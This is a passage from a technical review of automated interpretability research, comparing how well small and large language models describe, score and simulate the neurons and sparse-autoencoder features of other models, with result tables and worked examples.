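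The small scorer also makes the two explainers look more alike. The 70B explainer leads by 0.06 on fuzzing and 0.04 on detection with the 70B scorer, but by 0.02 on both with the 8B scorer.

*FADE* tested judges as small as 1 billion parameters on a slightly different task. Each judge read a passage and a description of a Gemma 2 2B feature, then rated the described concept as absent, partly present or clearly present in the passage. The table shows how often each judge gave the same rating as GPT-4o.

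| Judge | Size relative to Gemma 2 2B | GPT-4o says absent | Partly present | Clearly present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.5 | 64% | 22% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5 | 77% | 10% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 82% | 15% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (4-bit) | 35 | 89% | 32% | 93% |
| GPT-4o mini | undisclosed | 93% | 45% | 79% |

The 1B model is close to useless as a scorer, just as it was as an explainer. The 3B and 8B models recognise most clear cases, but *FADE* concludes that scorers smaller than 8B are probably not good enough for the best results.

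Even the 8B model has a problem that is only partly visible in the percentages. GPT-4o rated the concept absent in 243,233 passages and clearly present in only 19,716. The 8B judge disagreed on 18% of the first group, so it found at least some trace of the concept in about 44,000 passages where GPT-4o found none, more than twice the number of clear cases. GPT-4o mini did so in about 16,000. *FADE* discards passages rated "partly present" before computing responsiveness, so the harm depends on how many of the 44,000 the 8B judge rated as clear, which the published figures don't show. If it was even half, more than half of the passages it called clear would be wrong by GPT-4o's standard, and good descriptions would score poorly.

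The most recent test of a small simulator is Chen's, from late 2026. Chen used Llama 3.1 8B to simulate features of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, so even this simulator was about 65 times the size of its subject. Chen cut 64-token passages at random positions so that the simulator couldn't use position to guess where the activation was strongest. On 49 features, it averaged a simulation score of 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with descriptions shuffled between features, so it was clearly using what the descriptions said. Unlike the 8B simulator that Choi and colleagues fine-tuned, it had no special training for the task.

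Jev is a commercial model that picks from fixed answer options instead of writing text. On the same passages, it scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with the shuffled ones. Its maker does not disclose its architecture, so the difference can't be attributed to size. Jev also slightly outscored GPT-4's original simulations on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, by 0.197 to 0.160. Most of that lead came from telling active passages from inactive ones. When Chen compared rank correlations instead, GPT-4 was ahead by 0.083 to 0.074, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Chen did not run a current closed language model as a simulator, so it is unknown how far an 8B model falls short of the best one available in 2026.

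### How a weak simulator lowers the score of a good description

Part of the loss from a weak simulator is predictable. Let d stand for the activations that a perfect reader would predict from a description, a for the true activations and s for what the simulator actually predicts. Rescale all three to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose the description is fairly good, so that d and a have a correlation of 0.6, and the simulator is a good reader, so that s and d have a correlation of 0.9. Then

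s = 0.9 d + e

where e is the simulator's error. If e is unrelated to the true activations, it contributes nothing to the correlation between s and a, and the measured score is the product of the other two correlations:

0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

With a weaker simulator, whose predictions have a correlation of only 0.6 with those of the perfect reader, the same description gets

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

A score of 0.36 is therefore ambiguous, because the good simulator with a poor description would also produce it (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36). The weaker simulator cannot give any description more than 0.6, so none of OpenAI's neuron descriptions could have reached 0.8 if OpenAI had used that simulator in 2023.

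The weak simulator ranks descriptions in the same order as the good one, but with smaller gaps between their scores. Two descriptions with a true quality of 0.6 and 0.5 score 0.09 apart with the good simulator and 0.06 apart with the weak one. If the random variation in scores stays the same, detecting the smaller gap takes (0.09 / 0.06)², or 2.25, times as many features. The weak simulator is still cheaper overall if it costs a tenth as much to run per feature.

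The simulator's errors will often be related to the true activations, contrary to what the reasoning above assumes. In the bus-stop sentence, a weak simulator might ignore the words "directly after 'don't'" and predict activation on both occurrences of "stop". Both descriptions would then score 0.65. Errors can also raise the score of a bad description. If the simulator is given "the word 'stop'" and misses the second "stop", the broad description scores a perfect 1.

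The assumption can also fail if the test passages contain clues. Neuronpedia stores short passages centred on the strongest activation, and Chen found that a rule predicting activation on the middle token, without using a description, scored about 0.72 on 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.386 on the same passages with the descriptions. A simulator that learned to favour the middle token would score higher without using the descriptions any better. Chen trained a 22.7-million-parameter text encoder on such passages, and it scored 0.526 on new features, but the same encoder trained without descriptions scored 0.438.

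The four combinations of explainer and scorer allow a rough check on the assumption. If a scorer gets a fixed share of its yes-or-no answers wrong at random, every margin over 0.5 shrinks by the same factor. On the 70B explainer's descriptions, the 8B scorer reduces the fuzzing margin from 0.26 to 0.19, which is 73% of its size. The same factor would reduce the 8B explainer's score from 0.70 to 0.65, but the actual score is 0.67. So the small scorer seems to lower the scores of better descriptions more than random error would. It may be missing the qualifications that make them better, but the evidence is weak because the scores are medians rounded to two decimals.

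### Ranking descriptions and judging their quality

To compare two explainers, researchers only need to know which is better, and small scorers are reasonably good at judging this. The 8B scorer rated the 70B explainer higher on both tests, as the 70B scorer did. EleutherAI found that scores from scorers of different sizes correlate, though some sizes give higher scores than others. The risk is that a small scorer makes a real difference too small to see, as may have happened with the astronomy features.

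EleutherAI suggests fitting a calibration curve to predict a larger scorer's results from a small one's. A team would run both scorers on a sample of descriptions and only the small one on the rest. But in Chen's results, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81% as high as Jev on Neuronpedia's 17-token passages and 59% as high on the 64-token passages, with the same features and descriptions. A curve fitted on one kind of passage would therefore give the wrong answer on the other.

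Ranking individual features is much less reliable, whatever the scorer. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a new sample of activating passages, the ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous top ten about as often as expected by chance. Choosing between rival descriptions of one feature is also hard. When Chen had Jev score 105 descriptions of 49 features, using about ten long passages for each, the best-scoring description differed between two halves of the same test set roughly 30% of the time.

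More test passages would remove this kind of noise, but a larger scorer would not. A small scorer can score more passages with the same compute, so an 8B scorer on many passages could well rank descriptions better than a 70B scorer on a few. Extra passages would not fix systematic errors such as ignoring "directly after 'don't'", and nobody seems to have tested which combination of scorer size and number of passages works best.

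Fuzzing is also more sensitive to wording than simulation or detection. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded descriptions without changing their meaning, the intraclass correlation of the scores was between 0.82 and 0.93 for simulation and detection on both of their subject models, but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. An explainer could therefore get a higher or lower fuzzing score because of its phrasing alone.

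Small scorers cannot simply replace large ones for measuring the absolute quality of explanations. If the 8B model gives a score of 0.67 and the 70B model gives 0.76, the explanations may differ greatly in quality, or the scores may differ largely because of which model did the scoring, as the comparison above shows. Even the same model can give different average scores. The fuzzing results that Neuronpedia stores for Llama 3.1 70B average 0.812, while Chen got 0.861 by running the same model locally. That gap of 0.05 is not much smaller than the 0.07 between the 8B and 70B scorers.

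A scorer's accuracy also depends on the mix of passages in the test. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, has GPT-4o mini judge 14 passages per feature, of which ten are random and four activate the feature. If none of the random passages activates it, a judge that always answers "no" is right on 10 of the 14, or 71%. A weak judge that misses most activating passages could therefore still get a fairly high accuracy. Calculating accuracy separately for active and inactive passages and averaging the two would give the judge that always answers "no" 50%. Scoring shuffled descriptions, as Chen does, is another simple way to measure what score a given scorer gives to descriptions that have been matched to the wrong features.

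Large judges don't fully agree on quality either. In *From Input to Output* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol each judged descriptions of 250 features from SAEs trained on Gemma models. They agreed on 87.1% of pass-or-fail decisions about a feature's effect on the output and 80.4% of those about its overall function. The test included no small judge, but a realistic target for one would be to agree with GPT-5.6-Sol on about 80% of decisions about function, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did.

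## Small models trained to explain and to simulate

The small models described so far were general-purpose models following a prompt. Some of their failures, such as the 1B explainer's frequent errors in the answer format, occurred because they hadn't been trained on the task. Such training might fix these failures without making the model larger. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tried this in October 2024.

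Choi and colleagues at Transluce set out to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one copy of that model as a simulator and another as an explainer.

### Sampling many descriptions of one neuron

A neuron in this model can activate strongly in either a positive or a negative direction, and different text can trigger each. One neuron has its highest activations on phrases such as "east coast" and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest. The team therefore described each direction separately.

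They ran a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text through the subject, in passages of up to 95 tokens, and split the passages into training, validation and test sets. For each direction of a neuron, the explainer received 10 to 20 of the training passages with the most extreme activations, with double braces around the activating tokens. The format used by Bills and colleagues, which lists every token beside its activation, led to worse descriptions, perhaps because the numbers break up the text.

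The explainer then wrote k descriptions instead of one, and a simulator chose the best, a method called best-of-k sampling. One neuron in the last layer fires on the letters "ab" in words such as "stab" and "LAB", and on their Cyrillic equivalent. Of five sampled descriptions, one listed these fragments and scored 0.86. The other four, including one about stability and reliability, scored between 0.01 and 0.28, so a single sample would probably have missed the pattern.

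Sampling works best when the descriptions differ, so the team varied the passages and the worked example in each prompt. Chain of thought lowered the scores, and they suspect it made the samples too similar.

### An 8-billion-parameter simulator

Sampling 25 descriptions for each direction of every neuron produces about 23 million descriptions to score. A prompted simulator was too slow because it required a large model and a long prompt, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only to simulate. Given a description followed by a passage, the model predicts the activation at each token of the passage as a whole number from 0 to 10, instead of predicting the next token. The team scored each description on 25 validation passages, 20 strongly activating and five random.

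Ideally, the training data would pair real activations with accurate descriptions, but people would have to write those at great expense. The team got around this in two stages:

1. They took 2,109 neurons and paired each passage with a description picked at random from GPT-4o mini's samples, good or bad. This gave about 105,000 training examples for a first simulator.
2. The first simulator ranked the sampled descriptions of 2,000 new neurons. The team then trained a second simulator on the top-ranked description for each direction, with five passages apiece.

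Many of the first-stage descriptions were wrong, so the first simulator may have learned to rely on them less. The second was trained mostly on descriptions that fit, which should have taught it to follow them more closely.

The scoring took 2,891 GPU-hours and cost $5,174, or about $226 per million descriptions. The cost per passage was roughly a hundredth of EleutherAI's estimate for simulation with a prompted GPT-4o mini.

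### More samples, and then distillation

The average score of the best description rises with k along a power law. Choi and colleagues fitted the curve to results for up to 25 samples, and it correctly predicted the scores for 26 to 50. A rising power law with a ceiling has the form

S(k) = A − B · k⁻ᶜ

where A is the ceiling, B is the distance from the ceiling with one sample, and c sets how quickly that distance shrinks. With made-up values of A = 0.70, B = 0.30 and c = 0.5, one sample scores 0.40, four score 0.55, 25 score 0.64 and 100 score 0.67. The first three extra samples add 0.15, while the last 75 add only 0.03.

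Distillation gives the benefit of many samples without generating as many each time. The team sampled 50 descriptions from GPT-4o mini for each direction of 2,000 neurons, kept the best and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on them. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini would need about 150 samples to match the fine-tuned model's results with 50. They used the fine-tuned model, with 25 samples, to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Finally, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself on the best descriptions of 8,000 neurons.

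The resulting 8B explainer scored slightly higher than its teacher, the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. This is possible because it was trained on the best of every 25 attempts by the teacher. According to the fitted curves, each round of distillation also raised the ceiling on scores. But the team measured the advantage over GPT-4o mini only with their own simulator, which started from the same Llama model as the explainer.

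Describing all the neurons cost $15,951 for GPT-4o mini and $5,174 for simulation, or about $0.046 per neuron. That is over 200 times Paulo and colleagues' estimate for one-shot descriptions, mostly because the method writes 50 descriptions per neuron and scores them all. Using an agent would still cost much more.

### Why the winning description scores too high

Choosing the highest score from many noisy ones favours descriptions that got lucky. Suppose the 25 descriptions of a neuron have true qualities that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose also that the choice of test passages adds random error to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of

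√(0.10² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.11

The largest of 25 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to be 0.22 better than an average description. But real differences in quality account for only 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.05²), or 80%, of the variation, so the winner is really about 0.18 better and the other 0.04 is luck.

The measured gap happens to be about the same. For each of 100 neurons, Choi and colleagues chose the best of 25 descriptions on the validation passages and scored it again on the test passages. The two scores differed by 0.04 on average. They consider this a minor problem, and it doesn't affect their comparison with a human, which used the test passages. But the power law comes from validation scores, so part of the rise with k is also due to luck.

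Testing on fresh passages only detects inflation due to chance in the choice of passages. If the simulator systematically gives higher scores to some kinds of description, such as those that quote many example words, this will raise the winner's score on the test set as well. The true inflation could therefore be larger than 0.04.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) later took selection further. It used GPT-4o to revise descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and a fine-tuned 8B simulator to choose among eight candidates in each of up to five rounds. Revision raised the score by 0.05 to 0.10, but the reported scores came from the same simulator used to choose the descriptions, apparently on the same validation passages. The real gain may therefore be much smaller. If all 40 candidates from five rounds were equally good and the random error were again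 0.05, the highest-scoring one would still appear to be 0.11 better than average.

### The comparison with a human expert

Four experts wrote trial descriptions, and the highest scorer, an author of the study, then described 100 randomly chosen neurons. The expert saw the same passages as the explainer and could score drafts with the simulator and revise them. This took six hours and produced about three drafts per neuron. The expert was compared with the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini with 25 samples, not the 8B explainer. For both the expert and the model, the team chose the description that scored best on the validation passages and scored it on the test passages.

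| Simulator | Automated | Human | Neurons where the automated description won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

This result can be criticized as circular. The simulator was trained on GPT-4o mini's descriptions, and the explainer was then trained on the descriptions the simulator selected. The two models may share patterns of wording that people don't, and the simulator may select descriptions with those patterns for reasons unrelated to the neuron. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator could learn patterns that make no sense to a person.

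In one of the paper's examples, the human and automated descriptions of a neuron that responds to reinforcement learning both name the subject and list some typical words. A reader would find them about equally useful, but the automated description scored 0.83 and the human one 0.74, a gap larger than the average lead of 0.06.

The 70B simulator is a partial check because it had no training on these descriptions. If the automated descriptions had scored higher only because they suited the fine-tuned simulator, their lead should have disappeared with the 70B model. The lead fell from 0.06 to 0.04, but all the scores were lower. The automated and human descriptions each kept 62% of their score (0.38 / 0.61 and 0.34 / 0.55, respectively), as one would expect if the 70B model were simply a weaker simulator with no bias toward either kind.

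This makes it unlikely that shared habits explain the whole lead, but they could still explain some of it. The reported p-value of 0.02 implies that the lead under the 70B simulator could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.07. Both simulators are Llama 3.1 models, so they may share preferences that predate the fine-tuning. The explainer also had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert had three. Scores rise steeply over the first few samples, so this difference alone might account for the lead.

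### Checks from outside the system

Testing descriptions against the subject model's real activations, instead of a simulator's predictions, avoids much of the circularity. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on 2,560 of the same neurons. Gemini 1.5 Pro read each description and wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. A description passed if the neuron's average activation was higher on the first five than on the other five.

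Transluce's descriptions passed 89.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for one-shot descriptions by GPT-4o mini. So sampling and selection do produce better descriptions, even on a measure that doesn't involve a Llama simulator. But the test is easy to pass, because the neutral sentences were unrelated to the description, so even a vague description could pass. The test also included no human descriptions.

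*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the 8B explainer with a human expert on eight groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to answer a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The task was to describe which words in the prompt drive each group. Under the Transluce simulator, the explainer averaged 0.774 with the best of 20 samples, and the expert averaged 0.779. Each scored higher on four groups. The expert's four included all three groups that make the model say a particular kind of word, such as the name of a capital.

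The same study contains a clearer case of possible circularity, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 both described how each group changes the model's next word and did the scoring. The automated descriptions scored 0.812 and the human ones 0.648, a far bigger margin than in any of the other comparisons with human descriptions.

Some of the 8B explainer's winning descriptions are also hard to read, so a description can evidently help a simulator predict activations without being much use to a person. One that beat its rivals under the simulator begins "mentions of cities or cities, particularly state names" and then connects the word "Rapids" with New York. Arora and colleagues used a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn the descriptions into short labels for human readers, and it labelled this one "Iowa geography".

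### Training on the subject's activations

*SAEExplainer* replaces the simulator with the subject model during training as well. Its explainers are the same size as their subjects (8, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and take the direction of an SAE feature as input instead of example passages.

An explainer first learns to imitate Neuronpedia labels written by GPT-4o mini. It then writes six descriptions of each new feature. Another model writes four short texts from each description, and the subject model processes them. A description's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts. Direct preference optimisation then pairs the best description with a plausible one that scored at least 15% lower, and adjusts the explainer to make the first more likely and the second less likely. The improved explainer writes new descriptions for a second round.

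After the imitation stage, the explainer described one Gemma feature as "HTML tags and their attributes", but none of the ten test sentences based on that description activated the feature strongly. After the second round of feedback, it described the feature as the opening and closing tags for superscript text, and all ten sentences based on the new description activated it strongly.

The study compares the trained explainers with Neuronpedia labels written by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose sizes are undisclosed. The first column below shows Han and colleagues' measure, the share of new sentences written from a description that strongly activate the feature. It is averaged over six layers, two from each subject model, with 300 new features per layer. The second column shows how well three people could use the descriptions to choose which of two similar texts activates a feature. Guessing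 would get 25 out of 50.

| Explainer | Sentences that activate the feature | Correct human choices out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (Neuronpedia's default labels) | 27% | 31.0 |
| GPT-5 | 41% | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 40.7 |
| *SAEExplainer* | 49% | 43.7 |

The human test shows that people can use the descriptions, which the Transluce comparison did not show. The lead over Claude is only three answers in 50 and could easily be luck, but the lead over the original labels is far too large to be luck.

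The first measure closely resembles the training reward, although the team used different prompts for the two. The reward also favours narrow descriptions, because one that names a single reliable trigger earns the full reward even if the feature responds to many other things. The team saw signs of this when it increased the number of candidates per feature from two to ten. The sentences became more likely to activate the feature, but the descriptions became worse at predicting how the feature affects the subject's output.

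GPT-5 and Claude also had no feedback from the subject model. When Han and colleagues let GPT-5 test its own descriptions, its score on the same measure nearly doubled, though the features were different. A trained 8B explainer might therefore do worse than a frontier model that can run experiments.

Training takes fairly little compute, roughly ten hours on one GPU for each layer of an 8B or 9B subject. But for Gemma 2 9B, it used about 15,000 of the 16,384 features in each SAE. That left few for the finished explainer to describe for the first time, so at this scale the explainer mainly improves existing labels. On another layer, training on 10,000 features gave fairly stable results across repeated runs, but the study doesn't show how few would be enough.

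Feedback seems to matter more than the number of labels. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment that trained a model on explanations of about 45,000 SAE features. The model became much better at describing its own features but did not surpass the GPT-5 mini baseline. The experiment kept only features whose explanations had detection scores above 80%. This filter removes bad labels but doesn't choose among several descriptions of the same feature, so the model couldn't learn from the better ones. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also filters its training labels, using a judge model that marks down vague explanations such as "things" or "terms".

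### What training has not yet tested

In all of these systems, the trained explainer is as large as its subject. They show that a specialised 8B model can match or beat larger general-purpose models at describing an 8B subject, but not whether it could describe a 70B subject.

Encouragingly, no part of the Transluce method needs a model more capable than the subject. The explainer reads only text, and the subject's activations provide the signal that separates good descriptions from bad ones. But selection can only find descriptions the explainer can write. If a large model uses a concept the small one never proposes, more samples won't help, and the curve will level off at a lower point.

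No one appears to have published a test of Transluce's 8B explainer and simulator on Llama 3.1 70B, which would be a size ratio of 0.11. The test would be easy to run, because Transluce has published the weights of both models and Llama 3.1 70B divides text into the same tokens as the 8B model. A prompted 70B model could check the scores. Arora and colleagues did trace circuits in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, but they use the trained pair for models that share Llama 3's tokens, and Qwen3 does not.

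*SAEExplainer* could not run the same test without changes. It adds the feature's direction to the explainer's residual stream, so the explainer and the subject need residual streams of the same width, and a smaller model's is usually narrower. On a middle layer of Gemma 2 27B, its largest subject, only 27% of the sentences written from its descriptions activated the feature, compared with 54% on an earlier layer. GPT-5 and Claude did worse on both layers, with 19% each on the middle one, so the explainer's size is not the only source of difficulty there.

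## Models that read another model's activations

Activation readers are explainers that take the subject's activations or feature directions as input, as those in *SAEExplainer* do. They could detect information that never appears in the subject's text, such as an inference about who the user is. They also save work. *SAEVerbalizer* points out that a text-based explainer requires running the subject again over a large body of text for every new SAE, whereas a trained reader needs only the feature directions.

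The activations in a model's residual stream have meaning only within that model, unlike English text, which any language model can read. A small model that reads a larger model's activations therefore needs them translated into a form it can use, as well as the ability to describe them.

### How a reader takes in an activation

*Activation Oracles* uses a typical recipe. The subject processes a prompt, and the experimenter records its residual-stream activation at one or more tokens. The reader gets a prompt of its own, with the number of the layer the activations came from, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as whether the text is positive. After the reader's second layer, the experimenter adds the subject's activation to the reader's at each placeholder:

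h′ = h + s · ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the reader's own activation at the placeholder, v is the activation or feature direction from the subject, ‖ ‖ is a vector's length, and s is the injection strength, which is 1 in this recipe. The reader's remaining layers process h′ as they would any other activation, and the reader writes its answer. Training adjusts the reader's weights until its answers match known ones.

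Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20). Dividing v by its length gives (0, 1), multiplying by 5 gives (0, 5), and adding h gives h′ = (3, 9). If v were (0, 2), h′ would be the same, because the formula uses only the direction of v. This scaling lets one reader accept vectors of very different lengths.

The team added the vector because overwriting h made the activations grow too large during training. *SAEVerbalizer* also adds it, with a strength of 0.2. Strengths between 0.1 and 1 worked about equally well, with 53% to 56% of the reader's descriptions agreeing with reference labels, but at 0.01 only 16% did.

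### Translating between models of different widths

If the two residual streams have different widths, v does not fit into the formula. An adapter solves this by multiplying v by a matrix W, which has one row for each number in the reader's residual stream and one column for each number in the subject's. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* trains W together with the reader on labelled features, with a separate matrix for each layer of the subject. *SAEVerbalizer* fits W beforehand on ordinary text, with no labels. It runs the same text through both models, records the subject's activation x and the reader's activation y at each token, and chooses W and an offset b to minimise the average of

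‖W x + b − y‖²

The adapter's offset b does not affect how it translates a feature. Adding a feature v to an activation x changes the adapter's output by W(x + v) + b − (Wx + b) = Wv, so the reader model receives Wv in place of v.

When the subject is wider than the reader, W has fewer rows than columns, so it must send some directions to zero. Llama 3.1 70B has a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, and Llama 3.1 8B has one of 4,096. A matrix from the first to the second can preserve at most 4,096 independent directions and must send at least 4,096 others to zero. If two features differ only along those lost directions, the reader receives the same input for both. For example, a map from three numbers to two that drops the third turns both (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, −2) into (1, 0).

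This would do little harm if the discarded directions were random. Two random directions in 8,192 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.011, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Compressing them into 4,096 dimensions raises that only to about 0.016, so the reader could still tell them apart.

Fitting a linear map W from the subject's activations to the reader's discards the directions of features that the reader does not represent. Suppose the subject's activation is x = z₁u + z₂v, where z₁ and z₂ are the strengths of two unrelated features. The reader represents only the first feature, so its activation on the same token is y = z₁w. The map with the smallest error sends u to w and v to zero. This would happen even if the reader were as wide as the subject, because preserving a feature that the reader lacks does not reduce the error. Features that rarely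 fire also have little influence on W, since the error is an average over all tokens.

In practice W v would be very small rather than zero, and the injection formula then scales it up to full strength. The reader model would receive a leftover direction that looks like any other input and might describe it just as fluently. If this reasoning is right, translation into a small model should work for common concepts that both models represent, but for rare or advanced ones it could give a wrong description with no sign that anything was lost.

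### Whether a model explains itself best

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, which first appeared in November 2025, compares five models that read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. One is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, and two are closely related to it, the earlier Llama-3-8B and the chat version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The other two are Qwen3-8B, which is about as large but comes from a different developer, and Llama-3.1-70B, which is about nine times as large. The researchers trained each model on Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features and tested it on 1,550 features held out from training.

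A judge model rated how closely each description matched the Neuronpedia label, from 0 to 100, and the team also computed simulation scores. To test whether the readers could also describe other inputs, the team gave them whole residual-stream activations and the differences between activations on pairs of prompts. These inputs have no reference labels, so the tests use only the simulation score.

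| Reader | Judge, SAE features | Simulation, SAE features | Simulation, whole activations | Simulation, activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 0.451 | 0.497 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, low-rank training | 76.0 | 0.456 | 0.506 | 0.340 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 0.446 | 0.493 | 0.324 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 0.427 | 0.469 | 0.299 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 0.406 | 0.211 | 0.123 |
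| Llama-3.1-70B, random adapter | 63.9 | 0.395 | 0.126 | 0.122 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained adapter | 74.1 | 0.452 | 0.338 | 0.206 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 0.337 | 0.389 | 0.185 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five strengths | 40.1 | 0.364 | 0.433 | 0.210 |
| Neuronpedia label | 100 | 0.433 | – | – |

The study concludes that a model is best explained by itself, though the subject's close relatives do about as well as the subject. The two less similar models do worse, by an amount that depends on the input. With a pre-trained adapter, the 70B model is only 2 points behind the subject on the judge's ratings of SAE features and matches it on simulation. On whole activations, it falls far behind the subject and does worse than either copying the label of the most similar training feature or asking an untrained copy of the subject.

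The 70B model had two handicaps. The team gave it only low-rank training, which takes less compute than full training because it adjusts the weights through small add-on matrices. This is probably not the main problem, because the subject's own copy did just as well with low-rank training as with full training. The adapter is a more serious handicap. It also received only low-rank training, so an adapter that began as random numbers must have stayed largely random. The 63.9 in the table therefore measures how well a 70B model performs when its input passes through a largely random adapter, and the version with a pre-trained adapter is the fairer comparison.

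Qwen3-8B also began with a random adapter, although the team could train all of its weights. A pre-trained adapter raised the 70B model's rating by 10 points, but Qwen didn't have one. Some of Qwen's deficit may therefore come from poor translation by its adapter, which a better adapter would fix.

The judge may also underrate the readers. The team reviewed 100 descriptions that the judge had rated 0 and found that some were better than the reference. For example, one feature fires on phrases such as "rather than". Neuronpedia's label was about computational processes, while the trained reader correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

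A smaller experiment used Gemma-2-9B as the subject and reported only the judge's ratings. A copy of the subject scored 43, the subject's chat version 57 and Llama-3.1-8B 34. Since the chat version outscored the copy, similarity to the subject is not the only factor in how well a reader does. Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.9 times the size of Gemma-2-9B, is the only reader in the study that is smaller than its subject. It scored only one point more than the 33 achieved by copying the label of the most similar training feature.

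### Where the advantage comes from

A copy of the subject might do well because it can read the inserted vector or because it behaves as the subject does. Two further tasks in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* help to separate these explanations. In activation patching, the experimenter replaces some of the subject's activations on one prompt, such as "Paris is the capital of", with those from another, such as "Rome is the capital of". The reader must predict whether the subject's answer changes, and to what.

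With Qwen3-8B as the subject, a trained copy of Qwen predicted the full result 64.0% of the time, and a trained Llama-3.1-8B did so 54.1% of the time. A copy of Qwen trained without the activation still reached 59.9%, so most of Qwen's lead over Llama did not come from reading the activation. The copy probably did well because it would have answered the prompts much as the subject did.

The Qwen copy also did better than Llama on the other task, in which the reader sees a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: A" and predicts how the subject's answer would change without the hint. The copy got 83.4% right and Llama 58.1%, even though this task involves only text.

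The privileged access hypothesis holds that models have special access to their own workings. Barez and colleagues report mixed evidence for it. Some models can detect a concept that experimenters have injected into their activations, even without training for the task. However, Song and colleagues found that models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted that of other models.

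A copy also learns from fewer examples. With 1,024 labelled features per layer (0.8% of the training set), the copy of Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final rating from the judge, compared with 35% for Qwen3-8B. This would help with a new subject that has few reliable labels.

If similarity to the subject matters more than capability, small activation readers have a disadvantage that small text-based explainers don't, because the reader most similar to a 70B subject is another 70B model. A developer could train one, but that would give up the savings of a small explainer, and anyone who distrusts the subject may have little more reason to trust a copy of it. However, capability does not seem to be the main bottleneck. Given a suitable input, an 8B model describes another 8B model's features as well as a 70B model does, so a small reader might still be useful if a large subject's activations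 are translated well for it.

### Readers from 1 to 27 billion parameters

*SAEVerbalizer* provides the widest comparison of reader sizes. It trained Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters, each to describe features from its own SAEs. Only the layers after the injection point were trained, so that the feature directions would keep their meaning. A judge decided whether each description agreed with Neuronpedia's.

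The table shows the share that agreed on the Global Gold test set, which has 1,000 features per SAE. The reference labels for these features passed a strict quality check. Each reader trained on 12,000 labelled features per layer.

| Reader and subject | Earliest layer tested | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.6% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.2% | 30.4% | 20.6% | 10.0% |
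| Gemma 3 27B | 49.2% | 39.6% | 37.1% | 20.2% |

Agreement with the labels rises steeply with model size and usually falls at later layers, where fewer of the reading model's layers remain to process the injected direction. The ability comes from training. On the earliest layer, an untrained 27B model agreed with 1.2% of the labels, while one trained on only 1,500 features agreed with 41.3%. The trained model also worked on features from a different SAE for the same layer without further training.

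The measure depends heavily on wording, so a mismatch is not always an error. One feature always fires most strongly on the word "forever". Neuronpedia's description of it is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the 27B reader wrote "forever". For another feature, Neuronpedia describes "Gu" followed by letters, while the reader identified the prefix "gu-".

Each row pairs a reader with a subject of its own size, so the small models may score poorly because they are weak readers or because their features are harder to describe. The adapter experiments help separate these explanations by letting the 27B reader describe features from the smaller models. They compare it with small readers trained on 24,000 of their own features.

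| Features from | Read by the same model | Read by the 27B model through an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.7% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.4% | 32.1% |

Replacing the 1B reader with one 27 times as large raised agreement by less than 3 points, which could be partly chance with 1,000 features. The adapter must have lost some information, but the 4B result shows that a similar adapter can carry enough information for 32% agreement. The low figures for the 1B model are therefore probably due in part to its features, and the rise from 14.6% to 49.2% overstates what a larger reader adds.

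A 4B model that had trained on its own features beat a 27B model at reading them by 7 points, a gap too large to be chance. The 27B model read translated versions of the features, though it had trained on twice as many labels for its own. This result fits the finding that familiarity with the subject can matter more than capability.

### What transfers between small and large models

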